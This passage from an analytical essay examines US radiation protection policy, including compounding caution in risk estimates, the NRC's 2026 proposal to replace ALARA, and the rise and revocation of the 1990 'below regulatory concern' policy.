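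When health is the only reason for the spending, though, caution does compound. An operator who pays $20,000 per person-rem spends about $34 million for each death prevented, if the EPA's slope is correct. If the true slope at low doses is half as steep, the figure doubles to about $69 million, and if the doses are below a threshold for harm, the money prevents no deaths. Different people chose the cautious slope and the generous price, but their effects multiply.

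### Breyer and the last ten per cent

Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who later joined the Supreme Court, made the high cost of removing the last of a hazard famous in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. He described "tunnel vision", in which conscientious officials pursue a single goal so far that they do more harm than good. In his account, an agency can often remove most of a hazard at reasonable cost but then spends enormous sums on "the last 10 percent".

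His main example came from his own court. A ten-year effort to force the clean-up of a toxic waste dump in southern New Hampshire had produced a 40,000-page case record. The site was mostly clean, and all but one of the private parties had settled. The remaining party was fighting over the $9.3 million cost of incinerating soil that held small amounts of PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) and volatile organic compounds. Children could already have eaten small amounts of the dirt on 70 days a year without significant harm, and incineration would have raised that to 245 days. No children were eating the dirt, because the site was a swamp, and future building there seemed unlikely.

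The case involves compounding as well as tunnel vision. The danger from the soil was the product of its toxicity, the amount a child would eat each day, the number of days a child would eat it, and the chance that any child would be there. The $9.3 million increased the number of days a child could safely eat the soil, but the chance that a child would be there was already close to zero.

Breyer thought that agencies kept making such choices because public alarm, reactions in Congress and uncertain science reinforced one another. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants with the authority to compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save more lives.

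Others have argued that the last increment of safety can cause deaths as well as cost money. Shamoun, Calabrese and colleagues (2016), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, describe two ways this could happen. People may replace a restricted substance with something worse, and the cost of compliance leaves households with less to spend on their own health and safety. Both effects are possible, but they need the same scrutiny as the original risk. When the EPA proposed to cut lead in petrol in the 1980s, critics warned that refiners would add more benzene, which causes cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser recount that further analysis suggested benzene emissions would probably fall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded fuel.

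### Are the estimates really so cautious?

Adam Finkel, who had defended cautious defaults in the National Academies' 1994 report, answered Breyer in a 1995 law review article. He also made his case to general readers in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, while he was director of health standards at the federal workplace safety agency. One of his main points was that the same dose can be much more dangerous for one person than for another because of their genes, age or health. People who call an estimate "too high" usually treat the risk as a single unknown number.

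Suppose susceptibility to cancer follows the same distribution as the factors above, so that a person at the 95th percentile faces 3.16 times the median risk. An estimate three times too high for the typical person would then be about right for the person at the 95th percentile and too low for the most susceptible 5% of the population. At the time, the EPA's standard methods did not explicitly account for these differences, so part of the apparent excess caution compensated for a factor the assessors had left out.

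Finkel also argued that some defaults understate risk. Agencies have often treated untested chemicals as if they posed no risk. Standard cancer tests on rodents usually begin after weaning and end after two years, so they can miss the effects of exposure in the womb and cancers that appear late in life. Because the factors are multiplied, understating one can offset caution in another. If an assessor sets two of three factors at their 95th percentiles and the third, unknowingly, at its 5th, the result falls back to 3.16 times the median. If one factor is zero, the estimated risk is zero, however conservatively the others are set.

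This reply narrows the complaint about compounding but doesn't fully answer it. Allowing for sensitive people is a good reason to raise an estimate by a stated amount, and it would be better to include that allowance as a separate factor than to hope that unrelated exaggerations add up to the right margin. The reply also doesn't apply to cases like the New Hampshire swamp, where there was nobody to be exposed.

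The evidence that such cases are common is also disputed. Much of it came from tables of the cost per life saved by different regulations, especially one published in 1986 by John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office. Cancer rules appeared far more expensive than safety rules, and some appeared to cost billions of dollars per life saved. Breyer's book includes a version of the table.

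The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticized the table in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998). She found that several of the most expensive rules had never taken effect. Morrall had also replaced many of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones of his own, and had discounted future lives as accountants discount future income. Discounting greatly raises the apparent cost of rules that prevent cancer, which often appears decades after exposure. At 10% a year, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as about one-seventeenth of a death prevented today, so the rule looks about 17 times as expensive per life saved. At 3%, it looks only 2.4 times as expensive.

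A figure for cost per life is also a product of several factors, so its assumptions compound in the same way. If an analyst cuts the estimated risk tenfold and then discounts at 10% for 30 years, a rule that cost $5 million per life will appear to cost about $870 million per life. Economists have serious arguments for some discounting, and an agency's own risk estimate may well be too high, but readers of a cost-per-life table need to see its assumptions as much as readers of a cautious cancer estimate do. Heinzerling's critique does not refute individual cases of waste, but it badly weakens the claim that regulators were routinely spending billions to save a life.

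### What $9.53 million a year may leave out

In 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing ALARA and loosening a range of other requirements. It estimated that these changes together would save industry about $9.53 million a year, plus just under $1 million for federal and state regulators. These figures give one indication of what caution costs in radiation protection.

That sum comes to about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licence holders, according to *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff. *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017), from American Action Forum, an advocacy group critical of the burden, estimated that regulation costs a single nuclear plant $7.4 million to $15.5 million a year on an ongoing basis, mostly for paperwork.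 On those numbers, the proposal would save the entire industry roughly what one plant spends on complying with regulations.

The modest savings estimated from removing ALARA may be only weak evidence that it hasn't caused waste on a grand scale. The estimate measures what a rule change would save from now on, which may be much less than ALARA has cost over the years. Existing plants have already paid for their shielding. The NRC would also let licence holders keep their existing programmes, and many probably will, since labour costs, company rankings and habit will still push them towards low doses.

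The largest omission may be new reactors. According to the Associated Press report *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, did not expect major changes at existing large plants but thought clearer requirements could help companies designing smaller reactors move faster. The NRC acknowledged that it could not quantify some costs and benefits. Because reactors are expensive to build, even a modest reduction in delays could be worth more than $9.53 million a year. But nobody can credit the proposal with that benefit without evidence that radiation rules are delaying the designs. The Environmental Protection Network asked the NRC to identify projects that the rules had delayed or forced to redesign.

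The estimate also leaves out harm. The NRC's draft analysis lists greater exposure of workers and the public under "benefits", with health effects "of unknown magnitude" that the NRC expects to be minimal. According to the Environmental Protection Network, the analysis never calculates these effects. The group objected that an agency that keeps a linear model has to count the cancers the model predicts from any extra dose. It also warned that some costs might move to the EPA and the states, for instance if sites are left more contaminated.

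At the NRC's 2014 price of $5,200 per person-rem, savings of $9.53 million are worth about 1,830 person-rem, or one expected cancer death a year. Occupational Health & Safety reported that the average American plant had a collective dose of 97 person-rem in 2007, which comes to around 10,000 for the roughly 100 reactors then operating. If the proposal raised doses by about a fifth of that total, counting workers and the public at every kind of licensed site, the harm would cancel out the savings to industry. Adjusting the price for inflation would lower the break-even point. Doses may well rise by less, particularly if most plants carry on as before, but then the savings will probably be small too.

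## Whether cautious defaults are ever revised

ALARA had been part of American radiation rules for about fifty years before the NRC proposed to remove it. That fits a common complaint that precautionary rules tighten easily and almost never relax. If the complaint is right, the choice of a default matters more than it seems to, because an agency that starts out too cautious will stay too cautious whatever researchers find. American radiation rules are a good test of the complaint because people have spent 35 years trying to make them both stricter and looser.

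### Why a rule might only tighten

The burden of proof, which under LNT falls on anyone who argues for a threshold, is probably the most important mechanism. Even a very large study would struggle to meet it. Suppose researchers followed a million people who had each received 10 millisieverts, and found no extra cancer deaths at all. With a baseline risk $p$ of 20%, the largest slope that chance could still be hiding, at 95% confidence, is

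$$\frac{1.64\,\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{D} = \frac{1.64\,\sqrt{0.16/1{,}000{,}000}}{0.01} \approx 6.6\%\text{ per sievert}$$

That is above LNT's 5%, so even this ideal result would not rule out LNT. Lowering the ceiling to a tenth of LNT's slope would require a study of about 170 million people, and no study could lower it to zero. But one convincing finding of harm might be enough to justify a stricter rule.

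Fear of blame also discourages officials from relaxing rules. If people die after a rule is relaxed, the public can identify the victims and blame the decision, but nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a power plant that was too expensive to build. This effect should be weaker for small doses of radiation than for reactor accidents, because nobody can identify the victims of small doses either. But people who live near a plant and get cancer may still blame the plant. Strict limits help the operator answer them, which can give the industry good reason to want such limits when they cost little to meet. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the current very low limits on releases make it "very straightforward to rebut claims" that plants measurably harm their neighbours.

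Some statutes have anti-backsliding clauses, which forbid relaxing a standard. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA must review each drinking water standard at least every six years, but any revision must maintain or increase the protection of health. The Atomic Energy Act has no such clause, though the NRC faces a weaker constraint under the Clean Air Act. In 1996 the NRC set a level of 10 millirem a year for airborne releases from facilities other than power reactors, so that the EPA could find that the NRC's rules gave an "ample margin of safety" and withdraw its own. If the NRC loosens that level and the EPA no longer finds the margin ample, both agencies could end up regulating those releases again.

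Sunk costs also keep old rules in place. A company that has already paid for its shielding gains little when the requirement is dropped, and it may not mind if new competitors have to pay too. International harmonisation makes revision harder still, because a country that departs from the common standard has to explain why. ALARA, for example, appears in Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety and in the basic standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

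Most of these mechanisms can also keep rules from being tightened. A stricter rule needs evidence too, and it imposes new costs on companies that have already paid to meet the old one. An agency must go through a long process of notice, comment and reply to change a rule in either direction, so we might expect old rules to survive whether they are too strict or too lenient. A company can skip that process when it rewrites its own AI safety policy.

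### Refusals in both directions

In 1991 the NRC lowered its limit for the public to the ICRP's recommended 100 millirem a year, although facilities that struggled to comply could apply for a limit of up to 500. It kept its limit for workers at 5 rem a year rather than adopt the ICRP's recommended average of 2, citing its "regulatory experience."

The next attempt to align US rules with the ICRP's recommendations lasted 14 years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal, staff began the work in April 2002, while the ICRP was preparing its 2007 recommendations. In 2012 the staff asked permission to develop the case for a lower dose limit for workers. The commissioners refused, and they also refused to replace the rem with the sievert, but they approved work on newer methods of calculating dose. When the agency asked for comments in 2014, it received 90 individual responses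 and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the changes, largely because the writers doubted that the safety benefits would justify the costs. In December 2016 the NRC dropped the effort and declared the existing rules adequate. Its requirements for releases from power reactors still use dose calculations from the ICRP's 1959 recommendations.

The dose limit for the lens of the eye is a clearer case of resistance to tightening, because new research had found that cataracts may form at lower doses than experts used to think. In 2016 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an advisory body chartered by Congress, recommended cutting the limit for workers from 15 rem a year to 5. The NRC has left it at 15. It considers the findings preliminary and points out that 15 rem is less than half the ICRP's revised threshold for cataracts, which is roughly 50 rem. But if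 damage to the lens accumulates, a worker who received 15 rem every year would pass 50 rem in the fourth year.

In February 2015, while the alignment effort was still under way, the NRC received three petitions asking it to loosen its rules instead. The petitioners wanted it to stop relying on LNT, double the worker limit to 10 rem a year, raise the public limit a hundredfold to match, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. Their main scientific argument was hormesis, the idea that small doses are good for people. The NRC refused six and a half years later. It found "no compelling evidence" that hormesis was a valid basis for radiation rules, and noted that none of the national or international scientific advisory bodies supported using it. Some public commenters also argued that ALARA had led to excessive costs and held back the industry. The agency replied that ALARA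 required only reasonable measures.

The ratchet theory fits this record poorly. It correctly predicts the failure of the 2015 petitions, but it wrongly predicts that the NRC would have accepted at least some of the stricter limits that expert bodies kept recommending after 1991. The formal limits were hard to change in either direction.

The average plant worker's dose had fallen to about 3% of the legal limit by 2007, and the limit itself did not cause the decline. ALARA may well have acted as a ratchet. Once one plant achieves a lower dose, its result is evidence that the lower dose is "reasonably achievable" elsewhere, and other plants have to match it or explain why they can't. That would help explain the lack of a "reasonable stopping point" that the NRC complains about. ALARA was not the only cause of the decline, but the complaint about ratchets is much more plausible for an open-ended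 duty like ALARA than for a numerical limit.

### The executive order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses that would separate acceptable from unacceptable exposures. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order described the two principles as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and producing "irrational results", such as making plants protect people from doses below natural levels. That example is weaker than it sounds, because under a linear model 10 extra millirem add the same risk whether a person's natural dose is high or low. Comparing an additional dose with natural radiation helps show how small the risk is, but it doesn't show that the dose is harmless.

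The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and former weapons sites, acted first. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department removed ALARA from its radiation protection framework in January 2026 without directly replacing it, citing "economic and operational burdens" among its reasons. The change took about eight months, compared with the six and a half years the NRC spent on the petitions.

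The science had hardly shifted in the petitioners' favour since 2021. The main new evidence, the 2023 results from the international study of nuclear workers, supported a linear relationship between radiation dose and cancer risk. The NRC maintains that its 2021 account of ALARA "remains true today", and says that the order gave it an opportunity to fix problems in how people apply the principle. The deadlock ended because the political direction changed. Even a default that has survived many years of scientific argument can be overturned quickly if a president opposes it, without anyone first meeting the burden of proof.

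### What the NRC proposed in July 2026

The NRC kept the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which the order had called into question. It acknowledged that cells repair damage and may adapt to small doses, but it found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model." In places it calls the model the "linear dose response model" and says it will use only "selected aspects" of it. However, it does not add a threshold, and its own risk calculations still treat risk as proportional to dose all the way down to zero.

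The NRC also rejected a safe-dose limit for cancer. Such a limit would need a known threshold, and there is no scientific consensus that one exists. The NRC cited a 2020 analysis, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. A limit set below that would be far stricter for workers than the present 5 rem a year, so critics of LNT who want a safe-dose limit might object to the result.

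The regulations would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which specified doses trigger specified precautions. Workers who expect more than 100 millirem a year must receive training, and above 500 millirem the employer must monitor each worker's dose. Most of these requirements already exist, but the duty to keep looking for further dose reductions would change. Under guidance that the NRC plans to issue, a plant could decline any protective measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided, as long as doses stay within the legal limits.

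The planned guidance would let licence holders skip analysis of projected public doses below 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and the 100-millirem limit, they could use a cost-benefit test. The level for airborne releases would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year, and a facility that exceeded it would have to report to the NRC and consider corrective action where the cost was justified. Under the agency's linear dose-risk model, exposing 10,000 people at the current level for 70 years would cause an expected 3.5 fatal cancers, compared with nearly 9 at the proposed level.

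The main dose limits would stay the same, but with more exceptions. An employer could authorise a worker to receive up to 10 rem in one year if the five-year total stays within 25. A worker who received 1 rem in each of the previous four years could therefore receive the full 10 in the fifth. The existing rules contain a similar exception, but the employer must first establish the worker's lifetime dose, and the extra doses may not exceed 25 rem over a lifetime. No licence holder appears to have used this exception since 1991. The new version would count doses over only five years. Any licence holder could also request a public limit above 100 millirem, case by case, and the present 500-millirem ceiling on such requests would no longer apply.

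Many states regulate radioactive materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. They would also have to delete ALARA and adopt wording "essentially identical" to the federal rule, so harmonisation can spread a relaxation as well as prevent one.

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 15 July, with comments due by 31 August (Greenberg Traurig, 2026). More than 550 people joined a public meeting on 10 August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Several said they needed more time, but the agency had already refused to extend the deadline because a delay would interfere with the executive order's timetable. One participant asked whether the 25-millirem level for releases would revive "below regulatory concern", the NRC's old policy for doses too small to regulate. An official categorically denied that it would.

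In July the agency expected to finish the rule within months, as McDermott reported, but it appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. It has completed other work under the same order, including a rule on reactor test data that went from proposal to final text between April and October (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). If the radiation rule took as long, it would be finished in early 2027, but it is more contentious and may take longer.

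### The argument over the proposal

The best argument for the change is that nobody could tell when they had reduced doses enough. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh objects to an "open-ended expectation" of further reductions and argues that engineers design better when they know what the regulator requires. Some independent specialists agree that this was a problem. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, says in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) that people "just drove doses as low as possible" and lost sight of the word "reasonable". Bahadori supports the core of ALARA but thinks people have consistently misinterpreted it.

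Keeping LNT while dropping ALARA is also coherent, as the EPA's treatment of benzene shows. The NRC's case would be stronger if it had argued only that the risk below 25 millirem a year is too small to be worth a plant's time. But it also says there is evidence that cells adapt in ways that would reduce the harm from small releases, and Nuclear News points out that it cites no source for this.

The NRC (2026) overstated the case further in its press release, where it described the dose limits as "well below levels associated with known health effects". That is defensible for the public limit but wrong for the worker limit. A worker exposed to the limit of 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year reaches 100 millisieverts in two years, the top of the range where Brenner and colleagues found good evidence of extra cancers from exposure spread over time. The NRC is more careful in the proposal itself,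 where it warns readers not to treat the annual limits as "demarcations of safety".

David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that the worker limit of 5 rem a year isn't enough protection by itself. By his calculation, receiving that dose every year of a career would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by 20 percentage points. The federal institute for occupational health advises employers to keep exposure to carcinogens low enough to cause no more than one extra cancer per 10,000 workers, a risk 2,000 times smaller. Hardly anyone receives 5 rem a year, and the limit is not new, so his figure doesn't measure the harm the proposal would do. The NRC accepts that today's low doses result mostly from ALARA, but expects existing habits and its remaining rules to keep them low.

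Bahadori doubts that this will hold for the public. Plants now aim for levels well below 25 millirem a year, but he told Pappas it wasn't apparent to him that doses would "continue to stay low without that regulatory pressure". Whether they would stay low seems to me the hardest question to settle in advance.

The outcome depends on how operators behave once they are no longer required to look for ways to reduce doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could find out by continuing to collect and publish doses every year, but it proposes instead that facilities whose releases cause doses below 25 millirem a year keep their data on site for inspectors.

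Libby McClure, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who studies the Hanford nuclear site, argues that weaker standards will further harm already vulnerable communities near nuclear facilities, and that researchers have understudied and underestimated the effects of public exposure. She wrongly describes the NRC as abandoning LNT. If doses stay near their present levels, which for most facilities in the EPA's studies were 1 millirem a year or less, the added harm will be very small. But whatever risk there is will fall mostly on people who don't save money from the weaker standards.

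Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, favours the graded approach in principle but criticises the details. She would start individual dose monitoring at 100 millirem a year instead of 500. She also told Nuclear News that she could not see how to extend the annual limit "without considering lifetime exposure" and remain consistent with what is known about the risk. The linear model supports her on lifetime exposure. The NRC justifies allowing 10 rem in a year on the ground that risk depends on the total dose, and by the same reasoning the relevant total is the dose over a whole career.

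### Making agencies look again

If defaults mostly survive through inertia, one remedy is to force agencies to reconsider them, most bluntly by giving rules an expiry date. In January 2026 the NRC attached conditional expiry dates to certain regulations under a separate executive order on energy rules, but mainly to ones that few people wanted to defend. According to JD Supra's *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule*, most of the agency's regulations fell outside the order because they belong to permitting systems that Congress has authorised. The NRC chose rules it considered outdated, duplicative or seldom used. It had also planned an expiry date for the requirement that reactor designers assess the impact of a large aircraft, but withdrew that part after significant objections.

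Expiry dates would be a poor way to revise a default like the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. They would shift the burden of proof to the people who want to keep the default, and that shift would probably determine the outcome without anyone learning anything new about radiation.

A scheduled review is better suited, because the rule stays in force while the agency examines it. Radiation protection has never had much of a schedule for reviews. In both 1957 and 1991, American regulators said their standards could change with new knowledge or experience, but the NRC has made no major revision since 1991. A review also needs a stated test, or the agency can just announce that everything is adequate, as the NRC did in 2016. The "clearly superior" standard that the National Academies proposed in 2009 would work. "Consensus-supported" and "regulation-ready" are vaguer tests, although remarks at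 the August meeting suggest the NRC is waiting for the NCRP to recommend a replacement. An official at that meeting cited the same lack of consensus as the reason for leaving out radiation's non-cancer risks, so this test, too, can block both stricter and looser rules.

The backfit rule makes it harder for the NRC to tighten requirements. Under the rule, which covers power reactors and some other nuclear facilities, the NRC can generally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if the change would substantially increase safety and the increase justifies the cost. The agency can bypass that test when a change is necessary for adequate protection. Relaxations do not have to pass an equivalent test. The NRC concluded that the backfit rule does not apply to its 2026 proposal, because every change is either a voluntary relaxation or an extra way to comply.

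This could make the removal of ALARA hard to reverse. A later Commission that wanted to restore it would be adding a requirement, and while doses remained low it would struggle to show a substantial gain in safety. The exception for adequate protection would also be hard to use, since the NRC now maintains that the dose limits alone provide adequate protection. Plants that had kept their ALARA programmes would have little to object to, but a company that had designed a reactor without ALARA could argue that the NRC was changing the rules after the plant was built.

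## Why negligible-risk cut-offs fail politically: the below-regulatory-concern policy

The NRC suspended its original "below regulatory concern" policy, on doses too small to regulate, after about a year, and Congress then revoked it. That history gave an NRC official good reason to be emphatic when telling the August 2026 meeting that the agency was not reviving the policy.

ALARA sets no point at which people can stop trying to reduce doses, and a cut-off of this kind is an obvious remedy. The commissioners could set one without disputing LNT, but they needed the public to accept that some risks of fatal cancer are too small to bother with.

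### A policy that Congress had asked for

In the 1980s, American states were responsible for disposing of low-level radioactive waste, such as cleaning rags from nuclear plants and bedding from hospitals, and licensed disposal sites were short of space. In 1985, Congress passed a law that gave the NRC six months to set up procedures for exempting waste with so little radioactivity as to be, in Congress's unfortunate phrase, "below regulatory concern".

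On 29 August 1986 the NRC published a statement telling waste producers how to apply. The criteria included a maximum dose to any individual of "a few millirem" a year, according to Geer's *Below Regulatory Concern*, a 1991 law review note that attacks the NRC's later policy. That policy, dated 3 July 1990 and printed in the Federal Register (1990), extended the idea beyond waste to the land and buildings of closed nuclear sites, consumer products, and recycled equipment.

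Under the 1990 policy, a practice could qualify for exemption if the people it exposed most would receive, on average, less than 10 millirem a year. The threshold was 1 millirem for practices that spread radioactive material widely, such as consumer products, because one person might be exposed to several of them. The policy also set a threshold of 1,000 person-rem a year for the collective dose from each practice. Applicants could still seek exemption for a practice that exceeded these thresholds, but they would need a fuller justification.

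The commissioners used LNT with a slope of 0.0005 fatal cancers per rem, so the annual risk from 10 millirem is

$$0.01\text{ rem} \times 0.0005\text{ per rem} = 0.000005, \quad\text{or 5 in a million}$$

| Dose per year | Annual risk of fatal cancer | Risk over 70 years | Use in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 millirem | 5 in a million | 350 in a million | Criterion for practices that expose few people |
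| 1 millirem | 0.5 in a million | 35 in a million | Interim criterion for widespread practices |
| 0.1 millirem | 0.05 in a million | 3.5 in a million | Smaller doses could be left out of the collective total |

The commissioners wrote that they were identifying a level of risk at which further regulation was unwarranted, not asserting a threshold for harm. They pointed out that a return flight across the country gives a passenger about 5 millirem, and that people in Denver seemingly accept receiving 60 to 70 millirem a year more than people in Washington.

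### Three years from publication to withdrawal

Opposition began before the policy came out. By November 1989, the NRC (1989) had received about 250 letters on an earlier proposal. The nuclear industry estimated that 30% of the low-level waste from power plants, by volume, might qualify as below regulatory concern. The NRC received a local warrant opposing "unregulated dumping" of a third of the nation's low-level waste.

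The NRC's own short history describes a "firestorm of protest" after the policy was published. At public meetings held to explain the policy, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges. Geer reports that five states passed laws against putting the exempted waste in ordinary landfills, and that the campaign group Public Citizen, 28 other groups and the state of Maine sued.

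At a House hearing on 26 July 1990, officials from four states opposed the policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Contests Looser Curbs on Nuclear Waste Disposal*. The subcommittee released an internal EPA memo that described 10 millirem as too high. By September, a House committee was advancing a bill to revoke the policy. The NRC's chairman, Kenneth Carr, protested in a letter that the policy did not deregulate anything by itself, since each new waste exemption would need its own regulation, which would be open to public comment and court challenge.

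The NRC (1993) reports that in February 1991 it announced a process to build consensus and stopped acting on requests to exempt waste. In July it suspended the whole policy. It abandoned the consensus process in December because it could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked both the 1986 and 1990 statements in the Energy Policy Act of October 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew them in August 1993.

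The general numerical cut-off disappeared, but Congress let the NRC keep its power to grant exemptions, and the agency said it would go on considering them case by case. The 1985 instruction to exempt waste "below regulatory concern" is also still in the U.S. Code.

### From millirem to deaths

LNT makes any cut-off easy to attack because anyone can convert it into expected deaths. By the NRC's own estimate of risk per unit of dose, the collective criterion of 1,000 person-rem a year allows 0.5 expected deaths a year from each exempted practice. *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*, Thomas Cochran's critique for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called this "tantamount to a license to kill", provided the violence was random. Cochran argued that shooting a randomly chosen New Yorker is still murder, even though each resident's risk of being the victim is less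 than one in a million.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the gunman certainly kills someone and the exemption may not. Carr made a similar point in defending the policy, citing a United Nations scientific committee's conclusion that when a collective dose is only a few hundred person-rem, the most likely number of deaths is zero. If an exemption causes an expected half a death a year, the chance of no deaths in a given year is about 61%. But an agency grants many exemptions. James Curtiss, a commissioner who supported the policy but dissented from parts of it, thought it reasonable to expect fifteen practices near the limit. Together they would cause an expected 7.5 deaths a year, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 1,800.

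Cochran found a bigger problem in the rule that let assessors leave out doses below 0.1 millirem. If a long-lived gas spread around the northern hemisphere and gave 4 billion people just under 0.1 millirem a year, the true collective dose would be close to 400,000 person-rem, which under LNT means about 200 deaths a year, but assessors could count it as zero. Nobody had proposed such a release, and the NRC could have refused it on other grounds. Still, Cochran was right that the commissioners had rejected a threshold when describing the risk and then used one when calculating the collective dose.

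The same multiplication also predicts deaths under rules that attract much less anger. The public dose limit of 100 millirem a year allows ten times the individual risk of the highest exemption criterion. I think ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, explains much of the difference in anger. While that duty applies, a regulator never has to call any death acceptable. An exemption ends it, and the deaths that LNT still predicts look like deaths the government has decided to ignore.

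It also mattered who would bear the risk. People who fly across the country choose the trip and get something for the 5 millirem, but people who live near a landfill have not chosen to receive exempted waste and may never learn that it is there. Cochran complained that most of the benefits would go to the nuclear industry and most of the burden would fall on future generations. The NRC replied, in effect, that everyone would gain if regulators and hospitals could spend their time on larger risks. That may well be true, but the benefit is small and hard to see compared with a truckload of radioactive waste.

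The NRC made the policy harder to defend by declining to consider whether an exempted practice was worth having. It could tell people that the risk was small, but not why they should accept it. Radiation protection normally requires that a practice do more good than harm, a principle called justification. Carr thought such social judgments were outside the agency's expertise, while Curtiss wanted the NRC to keep the power to refuse a practice no matter how small its risk.

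### Was the number too high, or was the process wrong?

Some critics objected to the level of risk. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as insignificant, and the NRC acknowledged in the policy that this corresponded to between 0.01 and 0.1 millirem a year. By the NRC's estimate of risk per unit of dose, a lifetime at 10 millirem a year carries a risk of 350 in a million. Cochran added that this estimate left out cancers that people survive, and that the NRC had lowered it on the assumption that slow exposure does less harm. He thought the true figure was two to three times higher.

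The NRC's own specialists had also objected. In September 1988, the office in charge of nuclear materials refused to endorse a cut-off of 10 millirem but accepted 1 millirem, according to an agency document list.

The collective criterion was probably the weakest of the three numbers. Curtiss pointed out that 1,000 person-rem was ten times the level recommended by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had based its figure on the cost of a detailed analysis. That basis is sensible because a cut-off is useful when working out how to reduce a dose would cost more than the reduction could be worth. The NRC then valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000, so avoiding 100 person-rem was worth $100,000, about what a thorough analysis might cost. Avoiding 1,000 person-rem every year was worth $1 million a year, which should be more than enough to justify the analysis.

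Carr defended the figure by comparing it with products the NRC had already exempted. Smoke detectors gave Americans a total of 800 person-rem a year, watches with luminous tritium paint 1,200, and lantern mantles containing thorium 8,600. He said the public had found these exemptions acceptable. But most people had probably never heard of the exemptions, and someone who buys a smoke detector at least gets protection from fire in return for the dose.

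Other objections would have applied wherever the NRC set the cut-off. Carr wanted federal exemptions to bind the states, so that a state could not insist on sending exempted waste to a licensed site. He argued, reasonably, that without uniform rules one state might release a site for any use while its neighbour required people to dig up equally radioactive soil and bury it in a special facility, and companies would not know how much money to set aside for cleanup. Curtiss thought it "incongruous" for the NRC to call a risk too small to concern it and still dictate how a state should handle the waste.

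The states were also angry about secrecy. West Virginia received rubbish from other states, and one of its congressmen, Nick Rahall, won committee approval for an amendment requiring the NRC to arrange for a governor to be notified before exempted waste arrived. His office complained in a press release that nothing in the policy required anyone to track the waste afterwards (Office of Rep. Nick Rahall, 1990).

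The complaint about public comment was weaker. The groups that sued said the NRC had given the public no chance to comment on the draft, but the agency had invited comments on an earlier version and received hundreds. Carr was also right that the policy exempted nothing by itself. But its generality hurt it politically. When an agency proposes to exempt smoke detectors, their makers and users can defend them. The general policy alarmed people who might live near any future exemption, and there was not yet a specific useful product for supporters to defend.

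A lower number would have satisfied the NRC's own materials office and might have satisfied the EPA, but it would not have satisfied the states. In 1992, Congress revoked the policy instead of replacing 10 millirem with a stricter figure. It also allowed states to regulate the disposal and off-site incineration of low-level waste even if the NRC exempted it. This suggests that who decides mattered at least as much as the size of the risk.

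### Cut-offs that survived

Similar cut-offs have lasted elsewhere. In 1988 the IAEA recommended exemption criteria of around 1 millirem a year for individuals and 100 person-rem for the population. The European Union later wrote the 1-millirem criterion into its radiation safety rules. When Germany and other member states dismantle reactors, they use it for clearance, the release of material from regulatory control. Officials convert the dose into a concentration limit for each radioactive substance, so workers can measure a load of scrap metal and decide whether to release it.

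The European criterion is a tenth of the NRC's higher figure, which must have helped it gain acceptance. European governments also kept more control than American states would have had under the NRC's policy. France refused for decades to adopt general clearance levels, and only began to allow exceptions for some slightly radioactive metals in 2022. Even in Germany, plans to send cleared rubble to local landfills have met with protests.

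In the United States, a low dose limit was not enough to get a general release rule adopted. After 1992 the NRC spent years considering such a rule for slightly radioactive solid materials, and several senators told it that the idea was nearly identical to the policies Congress had revoked. By 2005 its staff had drafted a rule with a limit of 1 millirem a year and restrictions on how people could use the material. The commissioners declined to publish it, saying that the case-by-case approach already protected the public and that the agency had more urgent work.

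Yet the NRC did succeed with a number two and a half times the one that had caused the uproar in 1990. In 1997 its staff proposed a final rule that would let owners release a decommissioned nuclear site for any use if the remaining radioactivity gave people no more than 25 millirem a year. According to the NRC (1997), the rule kept ALARA below that level, so owners still had to reduce doses further where they reasonably could. The EPA disagreed sharply with the NRC over how clean such sites should be, but the rule survived. It governed the cleanup of places that were already contaminated, whereas the 1990 policy would have let people send radioactive material to new places and then stop looking for reductions. If these differences saved the 1997 rule, the 25-millirem level for releases that the NRC proposed in 2026 may be harder to defend without ALARA.

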